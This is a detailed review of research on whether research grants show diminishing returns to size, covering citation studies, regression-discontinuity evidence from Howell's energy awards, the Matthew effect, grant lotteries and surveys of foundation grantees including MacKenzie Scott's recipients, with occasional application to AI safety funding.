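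Jon Lorsch, who succeeded Berg, wrote in another NIGMS post that the flattening occurs because one scientist can supervise and train only so many people, and because the head of a larger laboratory spends more time on administration and grant applications. He made an exception for clinical trials and other applied projects that need large teams.

The NIGMS thresholds apply to an investigator's total annual funding from these NIH grants, not to a single grant. *Association of percentile ranking with citation impact and productivity* (Doyle, Quinn and colleagues, 2015) covers 1,755 individual grants that the US National Institute of Mental Health made between 2000 and 2009. Larger grants earned more citations, but according to Aagaard and colleagues, returns diminished above about $4.5 million. That is six times Berg's upper figure, but it covers the whole life of a grant and would come to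 $900,000 a year if spread over five years.

The best-funded researchers in Quebec did not stand out for either the number or the impact of their papers. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, compared the funding that 12,720 researchers received between 1998 and 2012 with their publications from 2000 to 2013. Each additional dollar generally yielded less when it went to a researcher who already had a lot of funding.

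Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, estimated how fast returns diminish. They studied 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution who held grants from the country's natural sciences council in 2002. They assumed that a researcher's impact *I* depends on funding *F* according to

*I* = *aF*<sup>*b*</sup>

The exponent *b* plays the same role as α in the formula for the best grant size, so returns diminish if *b* is below 1. For the number of papers, *b* was 0.40 in animal biology, 0.39 in ecology and evolution, and 0.84 in chemistry. When *b* is 0.40, a grant twice as large is associated with only 32% more papers.

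Their evidence is weaker for citations. *b* was 0.76 in animal biology, 0.73 in ecology and evolution, and 1.14 in chemistry, but none of these differed significantly from 1, so the data can't rule out that citations increase in proportion to funding. Funding explained at most 28% of the differences between researchers on any measure they used.

Fortin and Currie also compared each researcher's most cited paper, which may matter more to a funder hoping for rare successes. They estimated that the best paper of a researcher with twice the average funding would attract 58% more citations than the best paper of one with average funding. But the same money could support two researchers with average funding, and the better-funded researcher's best paper received 14% fewer citations on average than the best paper from such a pair. The two smaller grants also produced 20% more highly cited papers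 than the large one.

Japanese data include much smaller awards. Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, examined 182,810 grants in the life sciences and medicine that began between 1991 and 2013, some for less than 1 million yen (about $9,000 at 110 yen to the dollar). They counted papers and "emerging keywords", the subject labels whose use in the medical database PubMed was growing fastest in a given year. They classed a keyword as highly successful if, a decade later, it appeared more than 100 times and at least ten times as often as before. Labels connected with Nobel Prize-winning topics met both criteria.

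For grants of up to 5 million yen (about $45,000), total output rose linearly with total spending. Researchers with larger grants each produced more papers and emerging keywords, but the increase was less than proportional to the money. The number of highly successful keywords per researcher declined for grants above 50 million yen (about $450,000). The abstract gives the 5 million yen limit as a yearly amount, but the analysis sorts grants by their total amount.

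Ohniwa and colleagues counted only the lead researcher's papers. They acknowledge that this misses more of the output of large grants, which often support several groups. They divided grants below 5 million yen into three size ranges (under 1 million, 1–2 million and 2–5 million), and one straight line fitted all three. Their result therefore gives no clear sign that a $9,000 grant achieves more per dollar than a $40,000 one.

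| Study | Money measured | Where returns weaken | Multiple of a $5,000 grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIGMS | One investigator's main NIH grants, per year | Above $250,000–300,000 | 50 to 60 |
| Doyle and colleagues | One grant, in total | Above about $4.5 million | 900 |
| Ohniwa and colleagues | One grant, in total | Above 5 million yen (about $45,000) | 9 |

### Findings that favour larger grants

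Katz and Matter (2017), in *On the Biomedical Elite*, report one of the two exceptions in the review. They took US investigators who had NIH funding every year from 2005 to 2010 and ranked them by the amount they received. Those in the best-funded tenth published nearly twice as many papers as those in the next tenth, and also received more citations. The differences between ranks were largest at the top, where one would expect a plateau based on the other studies.

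However, Katz and Matter compared investigators by funding rank rather than by dollars, and funding rises steeply near the top. In 2010 the median investigator in the top tenth had $1.13 million from the NIH's standard laboratory grants, compared with $150,000 in the bottom 40%. Publishing twice as many papers as the next tenth would mean constant returns if the top tenth had twice as much money, but diminishing returns if it had three times as much. Katz and Matter also don't recommend concentrating funds. They argue that funding and publication counts reinforce each other, because papers help to win grants and grants pay for bigger laboratories that publish more papers.

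In the other exception, Yan, Wu and Song (2018) examined papers in core journals from seven scientific and medical disciplines and found that larger funding raised citations considerably. That is compatible with diminishing returns. If doubling a paper's funding raised its citations by 50%, a funder would still get more citations by splitting the same money between two papers.

### The money and the people who get it

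None of these researchers assigned grants at random. Large grants tend to go to scientists who were already productive, which makes the grants look more effective than they are. Large grants also go to expensive kinds of work, which makes them look less effective. A laboratory that keeps thousands of mice will publish fewer papers per dollar than a theorist with a laptop, even if both spend their money well.

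The Japanese study shows how strong the first effect can be. Researchers who won larger grants had already produced more papers and emerging keywords in the three years before the money arrived. Recipients in one category, Specially Promoted Research, had produced more highly successful keywords in those three years than in either of the next two three-year periods. One would expect this pattern if the agency was rewarding past success.

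Mairesse and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each researcher with themselves over time. They used the accounts of a small, highly selective US university from 2000 to 2010, which covered 1,544 grants averaging $440,000 over about four years. They credited a paper to a grant if the professor had written it with a student or postdoctoral researcher supported by the grant. A 10% larger grant was associated with 4.3% more papers, which implies about 35% more papers for a grant twice as large. This is close to what Fortin and Currie found for biologists and ecologists.

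When a professor's funding from other grants rose by 10%, the number of papers from the original grant also fell by 1.9%. Together, the two estimates imply that doubling all of a professor's grants would yield only about 18% more papers from each. To separate the effect of money from that of recent success, Mairesse and colleagues predicted the size of each grant from several factors, including how many grants the professor held. But winning many grants may be a sign of recent success, so the method may not fully separate the two.

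Fortin and Currie found even less effect when they followed the same researchers over time. An increase in funding from one four-year period to the next did not significantly increase how much researchers published. Their earlier publication record predicted their later output much better. Restrictions on the money may also matter. *Political Hegemony, Imitation Isomorphism, and Project Familiarity* (2024) lists earlier studies with conflicting results, including one of 807 British academics in which public funding was associated with more papers and citations, and industry funding with fewer.

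Another problem is that the Canadian and Japanese studies both counted everything a researcher published, including papers they would have published without the grant. This can make returns appear to diminish when they are constant. Suppose professors would each publish three papers without a grant, four with $30,000 and five with $60,000. Each $30,000 adds one paper, so giving two professors $30,000 each produces eight papers in total, the same as giving one $60,000 and the other nothing. But dividing each grant by all the papers its recipient publishes gives a cost of $7,500 per paper for the smaller grant and $12,000 for the larger one. Fitting Fortin and Currie's equation to the two grants gives a *b* of 0.32, which suggests steeply diminishing returns.

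Their comparison of one well-funded researcher with a pair has the same flaw, because it leaves out what the second person would have published without a grant. Everyone in the sample had a grant, so the data can't show how much that would have been. NIGMS counted only papers linked to its grants, which reduces the problem, but scientists may credit a grant with papers they would have written anyway.

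A South African study, Fedderke and Goldschmidt (2015), summarised by Aagaard and colleagues, matched holders of generously funded research chairs with similarly strong researchers who had none. The chairs brought moderate gains, but each additional paper cost 22 times as much as it did for the researchers without chairs. A study of 12 Scandinavian centres of excellence concluded that large grants added less to groups that were already highly successful than to less recognised ones. In both cases the problem seems to have been that the money went to people who already had plenty of support, so a large grant to somebody with very little might do much better.

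Some advocates of large grants reply that funders should concentrate on the best scientists because they are so much better than the rest. That works only if reviewers can recognise them. Among the grants that Doyle and colleagues studied, reviewers' scores were not associated with later papers or citations, although scientists' earlier funding and productivity helped predict citations. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations. But other researchers reanalysed the data and found that the scores were informative only for the top 2% of proposals, and hardly at all between there and the top 20%. Agencies usually set their funding cutoff somewhere in the top 10–20%, so a funder that makes more grants by going from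 the top 10% to the top 20% may lose very little quality.

### What papers and citations leave out

Scientists often take years to recognise an important new idea, so short-term citation counts will miss it. Ohniwa and colleagues note that papers on novel topics tend to appear in less prestigious journals and gain their citations late, so they counted keywords instead of citations. Aagaard and colleagues think standard measures are biased against novelty and therefore understate the benefits of spreading money widely. That is plausible if small grants support more unusual work, but citation studies can't show whether they do.

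The choice of measure can reverse a result. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 97,054 NIH grants to outside institutions with 1,594 for research in the agency's own laboratories. The outside grants produced more papers and citations per dollar, but the in-house grants produced more research per dollar that influenced later clinical work, which is closer to the NIH's purpose. The study didn't compare grants by size, but studies that do could easily have the same problem. An AI safety funder might care most about whether a company adopts a safety technique or a government changes a rule, and citation counts may not capture either.

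Counting a grantee's own papers also misses what the grant does for other people. Fortin and Currie expect student training to track funding closely, even where publications do not. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that telescopes, particle accelerators, supercomputers and large databases often need concentrated funding. Thousands of scientists may use one of these and publish under other grants.

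Evaluations that look only at publications also miss later funding, which matters for leverage. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a 2026 study of British awards, found no significant difference in papers or citations between successful and unsuccessful applicants, but the successful applicants went on to receive significantly more research income. Whether that income counts as leverage depends on what its funders would otherwise have supported.

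These comparisons also leave out the time that scientists spend applying for grants. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a survey in which lead researchers spent an average of 116 hours on each proposal to the US National Science Foundation. If a funder replaced one large grant with ten small ones and kept the same application form, the ten winners would spend 1,160 hours on proposals at that rate, and the unsuccessful applicants would spend many more. Small grants need much shorter applications to keep their advantage.

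### How far down the findings reach

Most grants that this literature calls small are tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. The group of smaller grants in the heart and lung study had a median of $1.03 million. The median investigator in Berg's data received about $220,000 in one year, 44 times the size of a $5,000 grant. Several of the studies that Aagaard and colleagues reviewed recommend spreading money over small and medium-sized teams, but those teams average about five to eight people. None of this evidence can show that a $5,000 grant achieves more per dollar than a $50,000 grant.

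Even studies of smaller awards provide little evidence on whether grant size matters. *Assessing the quality of studies funded by the Israel National Institute* covers health-policy grants made between 2010 and 2020. Studies that led to a publication had received an average of 153,882 shekels (about $44,000 at 3.5 shekels to the dollar), and those that did not had received 147,335 (about $42,000). The difference wasn't significant, but the averages were so close that the comparison could hardly have detected an effect of grant size.

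Fortin and Currie saw signs of a threshold at roughly $16,000–25,000 a year, below which a researcher's impact did not vary with funding, but they had too few data to be confident. If the threshold is real, researchers below it still published, but an extra $5,000 made no visible difference to their impact. That would count against small grants to established professors.

The Japanese study includes awards of under $9,000, the closest in any of these studies to the size of a microgrant. Those grants went to people at approved institutions and could pay for materials or assistants, but they didn't pay the lead researcher's salary. This makes them similar to a $5,000 grant that buys computing time for a salaried AI researcher. None of these studies includes newcomers who need a grant to cover a month's rent and food, which is a different situation.

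The upper thresholds are just as difficult to apply to large AI safety grants. Coefficient's renewal for Epoch AI is $68 million over three years, or almost $23 million a year. That is about 30 times the level at which Berg's investigators began to publish less, but Berg's figure is for one investigator, and Epoch is an organisation with many researchers. If the main limit is how many people one scientist can supervise, an organisation can hire more senior staff to supervise more people. Gigerenzer and colleagues make a similar point about very large scientific projects, which may have so many participants that each one receives relatively little.

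The evidence also comes from a narrow range of fields and countries. Of the 92 papers in the review, 44 deal with medical science, and more than half concern the United States or Canada. Estimates vary widely even within Canada, where the exponent is 0.40 for animal biology and 0.84 for chemistry. Using these as α in the formula for the best grant size, with a fixed cost of $2,000 and no minimum, gives about $1,300 for animal biology and $10,500 for chemistry. With the chemists' exponent for citations, 1.14, the best choice would be to put the whole budget into one grant.

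## Experiments and natural experiments on grant size

Studies that compare grants of different sizes usually compare different people as well. Economists get closer to the effect of the money with a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly missed one. Suppose officials rank ten applicants and have money for two. The two winners are probably stronger than the eight losers, so comparing the groups would overstate the grant's effect. But the applicants ranked second and third are nearly equal, and the third gets nothing only because the budget ran out. Luck could explain a difference within one pair, but it averages out across hundreds of competitions, and any gap that remains is probably the effect of the grant.

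Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line gives a biased result if officials can lift a favourite over it, so researchers check how the ranking works and whether the two groups were alike before the award. Even an unbiased comparison applies only to borderline applicants, who may gain more or less from a grant than top-ranked ones. And because everyone just above the line usually gets about the same sum, the comparison can't show the effect of giving half or twice as much.

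### A small first award and a large second one

A US Department of Energy programme for small businesses comes closest to testing small grants against large ones. In 2013, firms could apply for up to $150,000 to show, over about nine months, that a technology was feasible. The winners could then apply for up to $1 million to develop it over two years. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used the department's rankings of applicants and found that the first award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital.

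An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), gives more detail. The average competition had about ten applicants and 1.7 winners. The officials who ranked the firms didn't know how many awards a separate office would fund, so they couldn't easily place a favourite just above the cutoff. The award increased a firm's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and more than two-thirds of the effect came within two years. At that rate, the department spent about $1.7 million on first awards for each additional firm that attracted venture investors.

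The $1 million award had no consistent effect on venture capital. Some of Howell's estimates were slightly positive and others negative, and all were imprecise. The largest increase compatible with the data was 12 percentage points, or 1.2 points per $100,000, compared with 6 points per $100,000 for the first award.

Howell estimated what could happen if the department moved its whole budget for second awards to first awards. In 2012 it spent $38.3 million on 257 first awards and $111.9 million on 111 second awards. The second sum would have paid for about 750 more first awards. If each first award raises a firm's chance of getting venture capital by nine percentage points, the existing 257 would lead to about 23 additional firms with venture capital, and the 111 large second awards, on the most favourable estimate, to another 13. A programme of 1,007 small first awards would lead to about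 91, or 2.5 times as many as the existing first and second awards combined.

However, the firms that competed for the second award weren't representative of those that had won the first. About 37% of first-award winners never applied for the second, and 19% of these received venture capital within two years of the first award, compared with 8% or 9% of those that did apply. Firms typically receive the second award only after about two years, so these figures mostly reflect who applied rather than the effect of the $1 million. Founders told Howell that the application and reporting were so onerous that firms with private investors often didn't bother, and firms that had sold more than half their equity to investors weren't eligible. The large award therefore went mainly to firms that investors had already passed over. It might have done more for the others, or less, since they already had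 money.

The large award looks better when the outcome is patents. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, counted patents and gave more weight to those that later patents cited. The first award multiplied this count by about 2.5, and the second, which was nearly seven times as large, roughly doubled it. There were too few applicants for the second, $1 million award to adjust for their rank, so its estimated effect is too high if the department picked the better firms. The first award also led firms to employ about 19% more people, while the second had no significant effect on employment, revenue or wages. Howell's 2014 draft had found more patents after the first award but no gain in citations, so the effect on the quality of inventions is less certain than the effect on their number.

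### Why the first award worked

The award probably didn't help firms by showing investors that government experts thought well of them. The experts' rankings didn't predict which firms would succeed, once Howell took account of who had won, so an investor who knew this would have ignored the award. Nearly all of the thirty or so investors Howell interviewed said they did ignore it. The money also doesn't seem to have helped simply by making the firm richer, so that its founders could raise capital without giving up too much of the company. If it had, the $1 million award should have helped as well.

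The remaining explanation is that firms used the $150,000 to show that their technology worked. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that generates electricity from ocean waves, won a first award in May 2011 to test prototypes. That November it raised $1.6 million from venture investors, and its chief executive credited the testing. The theoretical case for small pilots rests on the same reasoning, except that here an outside investor learns from the result instead of the original funder. Once the firm has shown that the technology works, a second grant adds much less information.

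This is encouraging for a funder of small first grants, but $150,000 is thirty times $5,000. If the money works because it pays for a demonstration, a grant too small to fund one may have no effect. The director of one of the programmes also says there is a good deal of anecdotal evidence that the possibility of winning $1 million strongly motivates people to apply for the $150,000 award. A funder that offered only small grants might therefore get weaker applications.

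Applying could also take one or two employees two months of full-time work. With nearly six applicants for every award, that could come to between 12 and 23 person-months of work for each $150,000 granted, most of it done by firms that got nothing.

The effect also depended heavily on who received the money. Among firms no more than two years old, winners applied for about 12 times as many successful patents over three years as comparable losers, but there was no significant difference among older firms. Each previous award from the department reduced the effect on a firm's citation-weighted patents by 20%. Firms that won repeatedly therefore gained little, even though every first-stage award was small. This suggests part of the advantage of small grants in this programme came from giving them to newcomers.

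How an agency offers money can matter as much as the size of the grant. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of her research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes two kinds of competition that the US Air Force ran side by side. In one, firms had to propose a solution to a narrowly defined problem, such as replacing the silver paint on aircraft. In the other, they could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Winning an open competition made a firm more likely to raise venture capital, to patent and to have its technology used by the military, while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect on any of these outcomes. Howell concludes that a programme's design appears to matter more than the amount of funding.

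*The effects of business accelerators on venture performance* (2017) studied Start-Up Chile, a government programme for new companies, and found no evidence that cash and shared office space alone helped firms to raise money, grow or survive. When the programme added business training, the average amount that firms raised rose from $37,000 to $112,000, and their average number of employees rose from 0.9 to 1.8. A funder comparing a $5,000 grant with a $50,000 one might get more from either by adding a few hours of good advice, if it has someone who can provide it.

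Firms that won the energy awards didn't appear to take investment from the firms that lost to them. But Howell didn't measure the awards' effect on total venture investment in energy, so none of this establishes how much new money the awards brought to the field.

### When losers find other money

A large grant can have little effect because applicants who don't get it find other funding. In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (2011), Jacob and Lefgren examined all applications for the National Institutes of Health's standard research grants from 1980 to 2000. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, a 7% increase, which implies that an applicant would have published about 14 papers in that time without the grant.

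Jacob and Lefgren think the likely reason $1.7 million yielded only one extra paper is that scientists compete for money from many funders, and those who lose one grant turn to another source. If a typical unsuccessful applicant found $1.2 million elsewhere, the extra paper would have come from a $500,000 difference in funding. The other funder would also have had $1.2 million less for somebody else, and the comparison leaves out the papers that person would have written. The result is therefore good evidence that the agency's decision made little difference to these applicants, but poor evidence of what research money can achieve.

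The contrast with the energy firms may have more to do with access to other funding than with grant size. The $150,000 award had its largest effects on young firms and at times when venture capital was scarce, when rejected applicants would have had the most trouble finding other money. An established medical scientist with a good record has several places to apply. By this reasoning, a $500,000 grant to a researcher nobody else will fund could easily have more counterfactual impact per dollar than a hundred $5,000 grants to people who would otherwise have paid for the work from their savings.

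### Later money that follows the award

Researchers who narrowly win a grant often go on to win much more money than those who narrowly miss one, even when their work is no better. This is an example of the "Matthew effect", the tendency of people who already have success or recognition to receive more. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied a Dutch scheme that gives €250,000 to researchers who have recently finished a doctorate. The scheme sets a strict cutoff in review scores, so they could compare the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers in each competition.

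After four years, the narrow winners had received an average of €40,000 more from later grants than the narrow losers, and after eight years the gap was about €180,000. In total, the winners had received more than twice as much as the losers, not counting the original €250,000. The winners were also more likely to be full professors 10 to 16 years after the competition (28% versus 19%).

Their research doesn't explain the difference, because narrow winners and narrow losers had similar numbers of publications and citations both before and after the competition. A few other studies of early-career awards had similar results. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that a Russian award for medical researchers had no effect on papers, citations or completed dissertations.

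Part of the explanation is that narrow losers were less likely to apply for a later grant. In the Netherlands, 59% of narrow winners applied for the scheme's mid-career grant, compared with 40% of narrow losers, and 26% of all narrow winners received one, compared with 10% of all narrow losers. Among those who applied, about 44% of the winners and 25% of the losers were successful. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and succeeded at their own lower rate, about 15% of them would have received the grant, closing about 30% of the gap.

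The rest may come from reviewers who took the first grant as a sign of quality, or the money may have given winners time to write a better proposal. Bol and colleagues couldn't distinguish the two. Citations may also miss some improvements in the work. Still, if a funder's grantees have raised twice as much as other applicants, nothing in the Dutch data supports the conclusion that the grants made them better researchers.

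The €180,000 may not count as leverage either. It came from four major Dutch and European grant competitions. If those competitions had fixed budgets, Dutch science as a whole gained only if a winner beat someone from another country in the European competitions, or used the money better than the person who lost out.

The effect is probably smaller in most places than in the Netherlands. The Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’* describes a replication with more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes in four countries. Among applicants close to the funding line, 20% of those who won an early grant later won another, compared with 18% of those who narrowly missed one. This two-point gap could be due to chance, and is much smaller than the 16-point gap in the Dutch study. In a statistical model of all applicants, winners were also more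 likely to apply again. The researchers found little sign that reviewers favoured people with earlier grants.

If the main obstacle is that unsuccessful applicants give up, a funder can partly remove it without making a grant. Both research teams suggest telling these applicants how close they came. A short, encouraging letter to someone just below the funding cutoff costs almost nothing and might lead to some of the later applications that would otherwise have required a grant.

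Researchers can easily overstate this kind of follow-on funding, as a British study shows. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compared 408 winners of early-career awards with 406 unsuccessful applicants who had reached the final stage. It weighted the two groups to make them similar in age, earlier funding, publications and other recorded characteristics. It counted research income from the time of application, so the award itself may account for part of the winners' gain. It also left out 45 unsuccessful applicants who had won an early-career award elsewhere, and they were probably among the strongest. Among the women, winners received more citations than unsuccessful applicants, but there was no such difference among the men.

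Recognition can attract money even without a cash prize. In *Learning from Feedback*, Howell studied 87 competitions in which judges rank new ventures over one or more rounds. Winning a round increased a venture's chances of outside financing by about 35%, and the effect was greatest for ventures that finished just above the cutoff for winning and received no prize money. Unlike the energy department's rankings, the judges' rankings strongly predicted which ventures would succeed, so investors had good reason to heed them.

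Evidence on smaller awards also suggests that recognition helps recipients. Levratto and Quignon (2021), in *Innovation Performance and the Signal Effect*, studied a European Union programme that gave small firms €50,000 for a proof of concept. Recipients applied for more patents and obtained more credit than similar firms outside the programme, and the authors suggest that lenders took the grant as a sign of a good project. They matched firms on recorded characteristics, so the recipients may have been better in ways that the data don't capture. The results of the funded work might equally have persuaded lenders.

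If a funder's endorsement, rather than its money, attracts later donations, measures of leverage will make small grants look more effective than they are. A respected funder's approval might bring a project $50,000 from others whether the funder gave $5,000 or $500,000, and the smaller grant would then appear to have a hundred times the leverage. The funder could get the same result by publishing a list of projects it liked. But later donors may take a large grant as a stronger endorsement, which would narrow the difference.

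### Long and flexible funding

The best-known evidence for generous awards comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that supports selected biomedical scientists. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared its investigators with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health. The Howard Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and were more likely to move into new lines of research. The study followed 73 of them, appointed between 1993 and 1995, until 2006, according to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Make better science* (2009).

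The institute's funding tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and leaves its scientists free to experiment, as Azoulay and colleagues describe. The government grants, by contrast, had short review cycles, results specified in advance and little tolerance for failure at renewal. Azoulay and colleagues set out to study these incentives, and their findings support the idea that scientists take more risks when a failed experiment won't end their funding.

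It is much weaker evidence for large grants. A scientist with a longer, freer award might have done just as well with less money per year. To find out, a funder would have to give some scientists the same freedom with a smaller budget, or give ordinary grantees a larger budget under the old rules. In Myers and Tham's survey, the average professor valued an extra year at only about $50,000, which suggests that length alone isn't worth much to researchers. But the survey covered time, not the freedom to fail, which may be worth more.

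The comparison group is also less convincing than one made up of applicants who narrowly missed funding. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to government-funded scientists whose records resembled those of the Howard Hughes investigators, and compared how the two groups' work changed over time. This adjusts for differences that appear in the records, but not for anything that only the selection panel noticed, such as an unpublished idea that was about to succeed. An institute that is good at spotting such promise would appear to have made its scientists more creative, even if its money had no effect.

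*The effects of prize structures on innovative performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2020) avoids that problem with a field experiment at a large life sciences company. The experiment compared giving the whole prize to the best entry with dividing the same total among the ten best. The single prize led to significantly more novel ideas, and teams responded much more strongly than individuals.

Few experiments come this close to comparing one large award with ten small ones. But prizes reward people after the work, while grants pay for it in advance. A large prize can make people more ambitious because they still have to win it, so a large grant may not have the same effect. Prizes also don't help people who can't afford to take a month off to compete.

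### Drawing small grants by lot

Choosing grant recipients at random gives the fairest comparison, since even unrecorded differences between applicants should balance out. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, began doing this in 2022 with grants of up to £10,000, according to Times Higher Education's *British Academy trials awarding research grants by lottery* (2022). Evaluators check that each proposal is good enough, and a lottery picks the winners from those that pass. In autumn 2024 the academy extended the method to seed funding for early-career researchers, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended small research grants*.

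The results so far mostly concern who applies and who wins. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that many more scholars from ethnic minorities have applied and won grants, and that rejected applicants seem to accept the decision more readily. The British Academy's *Promising results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* reports that an evaluation of the long-term effects on applicants and award-holders is under way, with Philip Clarke and Adrian Barnett.

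That evaluation could be more useful to funders of small grants than the studies of firms and scientists above. The sums are close to those of a microgrant (a grant of up to about $10,000), and the comparison would cover everyone who passed the quality check, not only borderline cases. It could also help to separate the effect of money from that of recognition, because winning a lottery is no evidence that a proposal was better than the others that entered. If winners still raise more money later, the likely reasons are the work they did with the grant and the encouragement it gave them, unless later funders wrongly treat winning as a sign of merit.

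### Which comparisons vary the amount

Most of these studies compare a grant with no grant, and only a few vary the sum.

| Study | Comparison | Does the amount vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Howell, first award | About $150,000 or nothing | No |
| Howell, second award | Up to $1 million more or nothing more, after a first award | Only as an addition, and for firms that chose to apply |
| Jacob and Lefgren | About $1.7 million or no grant from the same agency | No |
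| Bol and colleagues | €250,000 or nothing | No |
| Azoulay and colleagues | Howard Hughes funding or ordinary government grants | Yes, together with length, freedom and selection |
| Graff Zivin and Lyons | One prize or ten, with the same total | Yes, but for prizes |
| British Academy | Up to £10,000 or nothing | No |

One natural experiment changes the size of a grant and little else. Some US states automatically add their own money to a firm's federal small-business award, so two firms that win the same award can receive different amounts depending on where and when they win it. Plausibly Exogenous' *Small Grants* (2021), from a newsletter that collects research designs, notes that Myers and Lanahan used this variation to estimate how much publicly funded research benefits others. The same variation could show whether firms with the extra money achieve proportionally more. But it would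 compare large awards with somewhat larger ones, and both are far larger than a microgrant.

A trial that randomly assigned both who received grants and how much they received would answer the question directly, but it might need tens of thousands of people. Suppose 10% of applicants find follow-on funding without a grant, and a $50,000 grant raises this to 19%, the same gain as in Howell's study. With about 240 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual significance level. A $5,000 grant costs a tenth as much, so it would match the larger one per dollar if it raised the chance of follow-on funding by only 0.9 points. Detecting an effect that small would take about 18,000 people in each group and $90 million in $5,000 grants. If the small grant raised the chance by 5 points, about 700 people in each group would be enough. A trial of realistic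 size could therefore show that small grants are much better value than large ones, but would be very unlikely to show that they are slightly worse.

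## What grantees and foundations report about large, long grants

Asking organisations what their grants did for them costs much less than running a trial of grant size, which would need thousands of people. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a US nonprofit, has surveyed foundations' grantees since 2003. The strongest practical case for fewer, larger grants is based on its results.

### Ratings from nearly 15,000 grantees

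*In Search of Impact* (Huang, Buchanan and Buteau, 2006) analysed surveys of grantees of 163 large foundations. About 63% of those invited responded. Among the respondents, 14,892 had received either a programme grant, for a particular project, or operating support, which they could spend on whatever they needed. The median programme grant was $60,000 and the median operating grant was $50,000. Nearly half of the grants lasted only a year.

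Grantees rated the foundation's impact on their organisation from 1 to 7. Those with operating support gave an average rating of 6.2, slightly above the 5.9 from those with programme grants. The gaps widened when Huang and colleagues also sorted the grants by size and length.

| Type of support | Grant size | Length | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | $150,000 or more | Five years or more | 6.6 |
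| Operating | $150,000 or more | One year | 6.5 |
| Programme | $150,000 or more | Five years or more | 6.3 |
| Either | Under $10,000 | Two years or more | 5.7 to 5.9 |
| Either | Under $10,000 | One year | 5.0 to 5.4 |

Huang and colleagues concluded that foundations should make larger and longer operating grants, but length made little difference to the ratings of large operating grants. It mattered more for the smallest grants, so a funder who can afford only a few thousand dollars might do better to promise the money over two years.

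The ratings can't be converted into impact per dollar. A $150,000 grant is more than 15 times as large as one under $10,000, and a seven-point scale can't measure whether it did 15 times as much good. Even the small one-year grants scored well above the midpoint of 4. The foundation's behaviour explained much more of the variation in ratings than the grant's type, size or length did. Grantees cared most about fair and responsive staff, clear goals and knowledge of the field.

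Of the 79 foundation chief executives who answered a separate survey, about half preferred to give programme grants and only 16% preferred operating support, although most agreed that operating support did more for the grantee. Those who preferred programme grants often said that they could connect the money to results more easily.

### MacKenzie Scott's gifts

Even $150,000 is small compared with the gifts of MacKenzie Scott, an American philanthropist who gave more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organisations in five years. Her researchers study most recipients without telling them, so the money often comes as a surprise. Recipients can spend it on anything, whenever they like, and have to report little or nothing.

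For *Breaking the Mold*, Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues (2025) surveyed the recipients in June 2024, the third year of the centre's study of these gifts, and 813 (43%) responded. The median gift was $5 million, or 77% of the organisation's budget for the previous year, and gifts ranged from $300,000 to $80 million. By comparison, the median grant in the centre's data on larger foundations is $123,000. Seventy per cent of respondents said the gift had significantly strengthened, or would significantly strengthen, their ability to achieve their mission. More than 80% reported no difficulty receiving or using the money, and 20 organisations reported a major problem. Results were similar in the study's two earlier years.

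An organisation that has just received $5 million has good reason to praise the donor, especially if it hopes for more. That hope is realistic, since 65% of Scott's December 2025 grants went to organisations she had funded before, according to Panorama Global, which analyses her giving every year. It also found that second gifts were on average more than three times as large as first ones. The survey was confidential, which should have made criticism easier. The centre had also received $10 million from Scott, but it paid for the study with other donors' money.

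Foundation leaders, who had less reason to be grateful than grantees, were less certain. Of the 243 who responded to a survey in autumn 2024 (a 31% response rate), about a third thought Scott's approach was quite or very effective at increasing the impact of the organisations she funded, and 36% said they didn't know.

Some effects of Scott's gifts show up in grantees' accounts, which is the best answer to the worry that gratitude biases what grantees report. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues compared recipients' tax filings with those of nonprofits that had similar budgets, causes and sources of income but received no gift from Scott. Two years after the gift, the median recipient's expenses had grown by nearly 50%, compared with about 25% in the other group. Recipients had twice as many months of expenses in reserve, and their median revenue was almost $5 million higher.

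Staff growth is also easy to check. About two-thirds of recipients had used the money to hire people, typically two. Of the recipients that hired, 97% had kept the new positions or added more. Turnover could be counted in the same way, but the survey mostly asked about intentions. Nearly 40% of leaders said they planned to stay in their jobs longer because of the gift.

However, a $5 million gift would have much of this effect on any organisation's accounts. For an organisation with the median budget of $7 million, an extra 25 percentage points of growth is $1.75 million a year, which the gift could cover for almost three years. Reserves were high partly because recipients hadn't spent the money. Even those that received it in 2020 had spent a median of 60%, and only 15% of all recipients had spent everything, so it is too early to say how many of the new jobs will remain once the gift is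 spent.

The higher revenue is more interesting because it might include new money from other donors. But Scott's team looked for stable finances, experienced leaders and signs of high potential. The comparison group wasn't matched on any of these, so the organisations she chose might have grown faster than the others even without her grants.

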